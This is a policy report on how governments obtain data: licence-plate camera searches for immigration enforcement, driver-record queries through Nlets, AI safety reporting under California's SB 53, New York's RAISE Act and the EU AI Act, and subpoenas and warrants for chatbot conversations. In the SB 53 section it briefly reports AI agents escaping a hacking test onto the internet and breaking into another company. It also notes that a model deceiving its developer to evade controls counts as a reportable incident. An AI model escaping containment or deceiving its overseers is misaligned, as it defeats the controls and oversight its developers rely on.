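New York's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act, which covers more than cameras, has banned formal and informal cooperation with ICE since 25 August 2026. A new Office of Immigrant Trust under the state's attorney general enforces the ban. On the day the ban took effect, S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group, and the civil rights organisation LatinoJustice PRLDEF reported that police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga had searched Flock for ICE. Some officers in the state gave "Immigration (civil/administrative)" as the reason for searches on drivers not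 suspected of a crime.

The groups also think that the State Police, the state's intelligence centre and the Lancaster police may have hidden immigration searches behind generic labels. Their evidence is weaker here because it rests on search patterns. But it points to the new ban's main difficulty, which is that the enforcement office can act only on searches it can see. S.T.O.P. wants the state to require police to fully document every plate search. The searches in the findings predate the ban, so they do not show whether it is working.

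### Filters and separate federal accounts

Flock says its customers control sharing. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in June 2025, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Two months later, the company conceded that it had "communicated poorly" about federal access. It then put federal users in a separate category and removed them from statewide and nationwide lookups. Departments can now recognise federal accounts more easily, which should reduce accidental sharing. The change does not affect searches that local officers run on behalf of federal agents.

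Flock first relied on filters to address that problem. In June 2025 it introduced a tool to block searches whose stated purpose broke state law. Officers found that "investigation" or "hehehe" got through the filter, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Flock replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable answers. The filters may also have made abuse harder to count, since both 404 Media and the Washington researchers had relied on officers openly typing "ICE".

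In August 2026 Flock announced that a department could decide which types of offence outsiders may search its cameras for, and that every search would need a case code. The ACLU objects that the system still depends on officers telling the truth. But a case code is better than a typed reason because an auditor can compare it with the department's files. Flock is also giving all customers a tool that flags unusual search behaviour, but no independent party has measured how much misuse it catches.

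About three dozen members of Congress wrote to ICE's acting director in late October 2026 to complain about surveillance "without judicial authorization" (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). Flock responds to such criticism by saying that it is the only major plate-reader company without a DHS contract.

### Leaving the network

Many cities have decided to leave Flock. In July 2026 alone, 21 customers, including the Los Angeles police, stopped using it or began to, according to The Week's *Tools of surveillance*. Immigration is only one reason. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes officers under investigation for using the system to track wives and former partners. The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds* reports that EFF examined ten months of nationwide logs and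 counted more than 50 agencies that had run searches related to protests.

Cancelling the contract stops new plate reads from entering the network, but it does not delete results that other agencies have already saved. Changing vendors does not necessarily reduce federal access either. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) recounts that ICE was using a plate database run by Motorola, a Flock competitor, by 2019. Denver left Flock for Axon in February 2026, with new rules on retention and on sharing information with federal authorities. Those rules will probably matter more than the change of company.

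Police forces that keep the cameras say the cameras solve crimes. Flock says its system aided about a million investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people, though a search can "aid" an investigation without determining its outcome. Outside studies of the cameras' effect on crime have produced conflicting results. Austin ended its contract in June 2025. In May 2026 its mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly.

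Soon after cameras went live in Lynnwood, Washington, in June 2025, the city's police department learned that a nationwide search feature gave outsiders more access than the city had authorised, and had the feature disabled. This limits what police elsewhere can find out about a car that passed through Lynnwood, but the city's own detectives can still search the cameras. The police chief, Cole Langdon, called the cameras "an invaluable investigative tool", according to Techdirt, a technology news site.

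### From a plate to a name and address

Immigration agents mostly find a car's owner from its plate through Nlets, a nonprofit message network that connects police and public safety agencies across the country. Nlets is decades older than Flock and holds no records itself. The UW Center for Human Rights' *Roadside Assist* (2026) describes how a query works. An agent enters the plate under a nine-character code that the FBI issues to each agency. Nlets checks the code and forwards the query to the state where the car is registered. In Washington, the query goes through a State Patrol system to the Department of Licensing, whose computers return the owner's name and address almost at once.

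The agent then searches federal immigration databases for the name and may stop the car within minutes. Immigration officers testified in federal court in Portland, Oregon, that they drove to areas they considered "target rich" and ran the plates of cars at random.

The *Democratic Congressmembers Letter regarding DHS use of Nlets* (2025) reports that police and other agencies sent over 290 million queries through Nlets in one year, including 292,114 from ICE's deportation branch and others in the agency and a further 605,116 from HSI. Federal agencies queried Washington's driver and vehicle data 2,671,776 times between January and November 2025. Many of those queries were for border checks and other lawful purposes, so the total is a poor measure of how many led to immigration arrests.

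The Washington researchers therefore looked for arrests that they could tie to a particular plate search, and had found nine by January 2026. In October, *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026), the centre's study of Maryland, Minnesota, New York and Washington, described the practice on a much larger scale. *How ICE Continues to Wield Washington's Own Data* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the researchers had by then confirmed 356 arrests in Washington since August 2025. The centre's director, Angelina Godoy, thinks this is a small fraction of the real number. By 11 November the count was 406, up from 64 in late July, according to the UW Center for Human Rights (2026), but some of the rise may come from the researchers confirming older cases.

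Washington has tried several times to stop this. In 2018, after *The Seattle Times* revealed that licensing staff were emailing driver records to immigration agents, the department stopped doing so unless a judge had issued a warrant. In August 2025 it closed ICE's accounts on its own search system, and in November the state blocked ICE's deportation branch on Nlets. Through the Static's *UWCHR examines DMV-to-DHS pipeline in four states and highlights four loopholes* (2026), an activist site's summary of the October study, reports that the state added HSI to the block in January 2026 but left CBP's access open.

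A blocked search returns a message that Washington prohibits the use of its systems for immigration enforcement. Agents often got around the block by repeating the search under a different agency code. In several confirmed cases, agents ran the query under a CBP code and an ICE team made the arrest. The researchers have linked 44 codes to the arrests. In FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report says Washington driver data was used in 58 immigration arrests*, Godoy compares the arrangement to lending someone a Netflix account.

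The state says it cannot shut off Nlets completely because criminal investigators need it too. But each state decides which agencies may query its data, and New York has cut off both ICE and CBP, according to the researchers' findings in The Spokesman-Review, a Spokane newspaper. The October study found that Washington and Maryland had shared data through Nlets in ways that broke their own laws, and reported no such evidence for New York or Minnesota. This suggests blocking whole agencies works better than blocking one branch at a time. Relying on the statute alone is risky. Zawodny (2026) reports in *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE* that agents have kept using Maryland's driver records for stops and arrests despite a new law meant to limit ICE's access.

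A complete block on Nlets would still leave other sources of the same records. In 2025, Washington State had contracts to sell driver and vehicle data to Experian, which also has a contract with ICE, and to 13 other companies. The state's contracts strictly limit use of the data for immigration enforcement, including by anyone who receives it from the buyer, but the state depends on the companies to honour those terms.

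The researchers want Washington to require a judicial warrant before immigration enforcement can access driver and vehicle records. The governor's office told a reporter that it was studying whether it could lawfully require one for civil immigration requests, according to OPB's *New UW report shows how feds gather Washington driver data* (2026). Such a rule would add a judge's review to a process that now takes seconds. It would also need some way to tell civil immigration queries from criminal ones, and agents have already switched codes when a search failed.

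## Records that AI laws require companies to make

The audit logs that exposed immigration searches of Washington's cameras were useful because they showed who had searched and why. Such records could be just as useful to a prosecutor or federal agent. Laws that regulate AI often require similar records, such as safety incident reports, risk assessments and logs of what a system did. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission regular bias audits and publish a summary of the results. The applicant data behind the summary stays with the employer, the vendor or the auditor, and nothing in the law protects it from a subpoena.

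### California's safety reports

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full version for five years.

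Developers must send two other kinds of record to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, giving the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be a federal law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

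The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an episode in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, found a way onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If nobody is hurt, an episode like that counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's file will probably stay small, even if the developer's logs of the same events are enormous.

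Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to see them. The act sets no date for deleting either kind.

The state attorney general or the office may send the federal government incident reports and employees' reports of safety concerns. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The act does not expressly permit them to share the quarterly summaries.

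Information can also reach federal officials without going through California. Employees who assess safety risks may report directly to a federal authority, and their employer may not punish them for it. The office may also accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, even if the federal rule does not require a copy for California, so a company that chose this option might report only to the federal government.

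### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The state is still building the office within the Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports. The office hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and has since opened registration for the largest developers. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes (2026), *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

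The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's text, including the five-year rule for unredacted documents and the lack of a deletion date for the state's own copies. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the largest must also register, name their main owners and renew the filing every two years. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the state could collect more records without a new vote in the legislature.

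New York's rule on sharing is looser than California's. The office may send both incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, a term broad enough to include federal agencies. It "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security but doesn't have to. A company that reports under an approved federal rule must send New York a copy at the same time, so the state would still learn of incidents when California might not.

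The act exempts incident reports from New York's freedom of information law, including reports that the office passes to another government body. The exemption cannot bind a federal agency, which would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act and its exceptions for trade secrets and confidential business information. The exemption for internal-risk summaries refers to summaries filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This seems to be a drafting error that a court would probably overlook, though a determined requester could raise it.

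Narayan proposes that New York share these reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that lack their own reporting law, but more custodians would then hold the reports, each subject to its own state's disclosure rules. The fight over the commercial drivers' database shows how attractive a pooled file can be to those seeking data.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

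The EU AI Act of 2024 will create far more records, because it covers many AI systems in everyday use as well as the most powerful models. It classes systems used for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control as "high-risk". Under Article 12, a high-risk system must log events automatically throughout its life. When police use a remote facial recognition system, its log is close to a list of the people they have looked for and found, because it must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result.

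The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and notify a national authority of the results.

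Most of the documentation and logs stay with the organisations that make them, but a national authority can demand them if it gives its reasons. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days and within ten if someone has died. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. Neither American act requires the state to delete the data. Article 78 also lets European authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement, so an American regulator could receive some of this information by consent.

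The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate documentation duties since August 2025.

### Why an exemption does not stop a subpoena

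An exemption from a public-records law lets officials refuse to show certain government files to members of the public, such as a journalist or a competitor. A federal subpoena does not depend on the public-records law, so officials cannot use the exemption to refuse one. Delaware had a stronger argument when it resisted the subpoena for its wage reports, because it could cite laws that made them confidential, and it still lost. A judge enforcing a federal subpoena for a Californian incident report might not need to decide whether federal law preempted SB 53, since producing the report would not breach the exemption.

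A privilege, which excuses the holder from producing evidence even to a court, would offer more protection. Congress has created some, including a statute that keeps certain road-safety reports that states compile for federal highway programmes out of court proceedings. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). A state legislature cannot create such a privilege for the AI reports it requires when a federal court is deciding a federal question, because federal privilege law applies there.

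The agency must still show that the reports are relevant to something it may investigate. An immigration officer would struggle to explain why he needed an account of a model escaping its controls. A grand jury investigating a cyberattack could easily show relevance, and so could the Federal Trade Commission if it suspected a company of misleading customers about safety. Justice Department lawyers are also likely to want these files. The department set up a task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

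Investigators would probably go to the developer for the details of an incident. The state's incident report might be only a paragraph long, but its date and description would be precise enough for them to draft a narrow subpoena for the company's logs. The developer could not rely on the state's public-records exemption, which covers only government files. If officials in California or New York were willing to share the report, investigators would not need a subpoena to get it.

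### What happens to the files when a law falls

The federal government could also challenge the state law that produced the records. Preemption would displace the law's rules but would not destroy the reports the state already held. SB 53 requires companies to report and sets safeguards on how the state handles the reports. A ruling against the law would have different effects on the reporting duty, the safeguards, and the existing reports, depending on how much of the law the court struck down.

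| What the court strikes down | New reports | Safeguards | Files already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole law | Stop | Lapse | Remain with the state as ordinary government records |
| Only the duty to report | Stop | Continue | Remain, with the same protection |
| Only a safeguard | Continue | The one struck down lapses | Remain, with less protection |

If a company persuaded a court to strike down the whole law, its old reports could become less protected. They would lose their special exemption from public-records law, and the company would have to rely on general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets. California's limits on staff access would also end, as would its instruction to weigh the risks before sending reports to the federal government. The company could ask the judge to order the state to return or destroy the files, but an order that only forbade enforcement would not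 require this. The company's five-year duty to keep unredacted documents would end too, so it could delete them unless a lawsuit or investigation required it to preserve them.

Courts are more likely to strike down only part of either act because both have severability clauses, which direct courts to keep whatever can stand without the invalid part. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions, and the rest of the law remained.

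The people or companies described in the files are worst off if a law loses only its safeguard, because the state goes on collecting information about them. In Oregon, the Ninth Circuit set aside the rule that federal drug agents needed a court order to get records from the state's prescription database, but pharmacies still had to report the prescriptions. The same could happen to an AI law if a court held that its limit on sharing obstructed a federal investigation but found nothing wrong with its duty to report.

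The reach of an injunction may also depend on who sues. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have generally had to limit an injunction to what the plaintiffs need. If one developer won a case against SB 53, California might have to stop collecting that company's reports while its competitors kept filing. If the United States won, the order could cover all the companies.

Legislators can reduce these risks by putting the confidentiality rule in the general public-records statute instead of the AI act, so that the rule is more likely to survive if the AI act is no longer in force. They can also set a deletion date for the state's copies, which neither California nor New York has done.

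A preemption ruling on AI companies' safety reports would not normally loosen a state's limits on its own police. Under *Murphy*, Congress can preempt state regulation of private companies, but it cannot forbid a legislature to restrict what state employees do with license plate data. Washington's requirement that vendors turn off sharing by default is more vulnerable to preemption because it regulates companies. The state could defend it as a condition of the services its own agencies buy.

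### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws on the ground that they burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal law or are otherwise unlawful. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. This is the part of the order most directly aimed at laws like SB 53. The order also called for a proposed federal statute, which should not preempt states' own purchase and use of AI.

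The order does not itself preempt any state law, because preemption requires a valid federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal move since the order, argues that neither a president nor an agency can void state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This is slightly overstated for agencies, which can preempt state law when Congress has authorised them to. The Commission would have to find that authority in communications statutes written with telephone and broadcasting companies in mind.

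Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The main court fights have concerned laws unlike SB 53. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images. That law bans a product and has little to do with regulatory filings. The judge had not yet decided whether to block the ban when Constantin (2026) described the case in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

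Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" would have made companies write impact assessments for AI systems used in important decisions and keep them for at least three years. In August 2025, the state postponed the start of these duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October explainer, treats the court fight over Colorado as the test case. But Sequeira (2026) reported that July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that the state had already repealed the law by the time a federal proposal singled it out. The political pressure therefore ended the duty after companies had little or no time to build up files under it.

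Congress could preempt state laws much more securely than the president could. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The 269-page bill, the Great American AI Act, would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Because the suspension covers AI development, it would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more directly than it would threaten a city's rules for its cameras.

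The same draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That act encourages companies to give the federal government technical details of cyber threats, and it exempts what they share from state and federal public-records laws. A developer whose model was involved in a hack might therefore voluntarily give the federal government some of the same information, under a confidentiality rule that states cannot change.

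Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info. The draft's chances look poorer next year, when Democrats take control of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in November, though a federal standard could follow. If that standard required developers to report to a federal regulator, federal officials would have their own safety records, and a state's limits on sharing its copies would matter much less.

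## Chatbot conversations held by AI companies

Most of an AI company's records about people are conversations. Prosecutors and private litigants may want these far more than safety reports, which describe a model's failures and are a small part of what the company holds. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversation logs in the ordinary course of business. These logs may include discussions of a user's illness, marriage or legal problems.

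### What a company keeps, and for how long

OpenAI divides its records into content and non-content data. Content is the text and files that users enter and the chatbot's replies. Non-content data includes the user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history. Content reveals more, but an investigator looking at an anonymous account may want the non-content data first, because it can identify the user.

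How long OpenAI keeps content depends on the product, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). When a consumer deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. In the versions sold to large organisations and universities, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats. When businesses access the models directly through a programming interface, OpenAI normally removes the logs after 30 days, but some businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which it never logs their prompts or replies. The 30-day periods all have an exception for data that the law requires OpenAI to keep, and in 2025 a court order applied that exception to most consumer accounts.

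### A 1986 law on stored messages

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the legal process that the government must use to get data from communications companies. The requirements depend on the kind of data and, for content, on the kind of company.

| Data | Chatbot example | What the government needs under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic account details | Name, address, login times, network address, means of payment | A subpoena, which may be administrative |
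| Other account records | Logs of which features the account used | A judge's order based on specific facts, or a warrant |
| Content, if the company is an "electronic communication service" | Prompts, replies and files up to 180 days old | A warrant |
| Content, if the company is a "remote computing service" | The same, of any age | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the user |

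Large technology companies rarely accept the subpoena option in the last row. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of stored email, and companies have since asked for one nationwide. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content and accepts a subpoena for other data. It also promises to notify users before disclosure, except when the law forbids notice or in cases such as emergencies.

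An immigration officer can use an administrative subpoena to obtain the name and network address behind an account, but would need a criminal search warrant to read the conversations. That warrant requires evidence of a crime, and being in the country unlawfully is often only a civil violation. Conversations are therefore better protected than Delaware's wage reports were, if the act covers chatbots or companies follow their policies.

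The act's coverage of chatbot conversations is uncertain because it was written with email and rented computer time in mind. An email provider carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot company receives the prompt itself and its model writes the reply, so the company may not offer a "communication service" at all. "Remote computing" seems a better fit, since the model processes the user's text. But the act protects content held by a computing service only if the company is not allowed to look at it for purposes other than storage or processing. A company that trains new models on its users' conversations may fail that condition, so the legal protection of a conversation could depend on the user's privacy settings.

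If neither category fits, the act does not restrict the company. The government could try to get the conversations with an ordinary subpoena, the company could hand them over voluntarily, and the user could rely only on the Fourth Amendment. Even if the act applies, it lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and a chatbot company could argue that it is the recipient.

Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thinks the act clearly covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that website visitors, like chatbot users, exchange data with a computer instead of a person. Courts have treated exchanges with websites as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and some have held that search queries are content. A prompt resembles a search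 query, and the reply reveals what the prompt was about. The federal government seems to agree with her, because it cited the act when it sought a warrant from OpenAI, though she concedes that the agent may simply have copied a standard form.

Her comparison with websites is convincing on whether prompts are communications, but less so on the training problem, which concerns what the company may do with the text afterwards. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* three months after she wrote, and the ruling gives users a second argument. If people keep a constitutional privacy interest in a few hours of location data held by Google, they have a strong claim to one in months of conversation. Lower courts will still have to extend the ruling from location data to text.

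### The order to stop deleting

The largest compelled disclosure of chatbot conversations so far came from a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their work and whether people use it to get around paywalls. The conversation logs are the obvious evidence, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

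In January 2025 the publishers raised the deletions with Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence in New York. She refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and what law, if any, prevented it from doing so. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world that give people a right to deletion.

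By May, OpenAI had still not told Wang whether it would preserve those chats without an order, and the publishers had supplied figures suggesting that the deletions were substantial. Wang's order of 13 May 2025 directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether because of a user's request or because of the "numerous privacy laws and regulations" that OpenAI had invoked. The two-page order did not examine any of those laws.

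OpenAI asked her to reconsider, without success, and appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that the order was vastly overbroad and broke its promises to users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used them to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). People also delete chats because they are embarrassing or private, or to keep their accounts tidy. But a preservation order requires only that the material might contain evidence, so a plausible guess about a minority of users was enough to suspend deletion for the rest.

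The order covered the free and paid consumer versions, the version for small teams, and most business traffic through the API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI did not store. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI began keeping deleted chats in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June. For about three weeks, people deleted conversations without knowing that OpenAI would keep them.

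OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them, and only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant creates such an obligation, so a newspaper's lawsuit could have made a chat that a user deleted in June 2025 available to the police.

The conflict was sharper for European users, who have a right to have their data erased under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American order does not qualify, although a separate exception for defending legal claims might have helped OpenAI. Neither Wang's order nor OpenAI's June list of unaffected users exempted Europeans. OpenAI addressed whether compliance violated the GDPR on the same page as that list, but said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

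The two sides agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats. OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats from 26 September, and it could release older ones from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It still had to preserve the other chats it already held, including those Americans had deleted that summer, along with output from certain agreed accounts. In October OpenAI described what remained as limited user data from April to September 2025.

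### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs and, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million consumer chats, and OpenAI spent two and a half months removing identifying details from them. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. The publishers insisted on all 20 million, and the parties disagreed about whether OpenAI had already promised to hand them over.

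Wang's order of 7 November 2025 gave the publishers the whole sample. She held that the removal of identifying details and an existing court order restricting use of the evidence adequately protected users. She also relied on a Californian case in which music publishers sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, and the court ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic's willingness to produce its users' conversations should not bind anyone else.

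Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose calls the government wiretaps, but Stein found the comparison weak because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. He found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard is deferential, so he did not have to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing.

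OpenAI complied, with controls meant to stop the publishers from copying material not directly relevant to the case. Removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous, because someone who describes an unusual job, a town and a family dispute may still be recognisable. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but Wang's November order did not mention the act. The act may therefore do little to protect chatbot users in civil cases against the AI company, even though people expect it to protect them from the police.

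In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, once the parties had agreed how to remove identifying details. The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions. In their joint brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of misdescribing its searchable collections so that they would settle for the smaller sample, and of deleting or compressing billions of conversations. OpenAI's chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to the end of October, mentions neither the March order nor the motion for sanctions.

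### Warrants for prompts

The first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public in Maine in October 2025. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, found it in unsealed court records. HSI, ICE's investigative branch, was trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The prompts seem unrelated to the crimes.

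The agent asked a judge for a warrant to find the account from those texts. HSI sought the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Police usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's messages, but here they started with the messages and asked who had written them, which lawyers call a reverse warrant. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, judged this one properly limited because a particular prompt and two long, distinctive replies were unlikely to match more than one account.

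She is concerned about what comes next. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to obtain abortion pills, for example, would sweep in people with no connection to any crime. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which should exclude such a request, but a company's policy cannot override a valid warrant. The doubts about geofence warrants after *Chatrie* also apply to such a broad warrant, and they give judges a better reason to refuse it than the policy does.

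Google's experience with location data suggests how quickly legal demands for user data can grow. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the American warrants Google received, until it changed how it stored the data and could no longer answer them. The FBI has since obtained a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, also with a warrant. xAI's policy requires only "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which is less strict than OpenAI's policy.

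### United States v. Heppner

Investigators can also find conversations on the user's own devices. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was under investigation for a fraud that allegedly cost investors more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized material that included about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege covered the documents, because he had given Claude information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them.

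In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege and described the question as new in American law. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff first reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect prompts and replies, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

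Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Rakoff reasoned that if they had, Claude might have counted as their agent. Rakoff also held that any privileged information Heppner typed into Claude had lost its protection, just as if Heppner had told another outsider.

Heppner also invoked the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected the claim because the doctrine is meant to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted alone. A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan had protected the chatbot material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The rulings do not directly conflict, because a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's preparation. The odd result is that a litigant who can afford a lawyer may have less protection for his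 own notes than one who cannot.

Rakoff's decision did not make conversations available without a warrant. The FBI had a warrant for Heppner's home, and his lawyers did not challenge it. The tests for privilege and constitutional privacy also differ, because a single disclosure to an outsider can destroy a privilege but, after *Chatrie*, need not end a constitutional claim. The decision's remarks on confidentiality are still the part an agency would be most likely to quote elsewhere, since a user who cannot expect confidentiality might seem to have no constitutional privacy either.

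### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests every six months. The latest, in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, cover January to June 2026.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests, and one of the ten emergency requests. It reports national security demands separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for that period.

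Anthropic receives far fewer requests. Its latest report, covering the second half of 2025, lists two content requests and 20 non-content requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests and seven of the others. Agencies also sent it seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. A preservation request freezes data for 90 days, without a judge's involvement, while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process.

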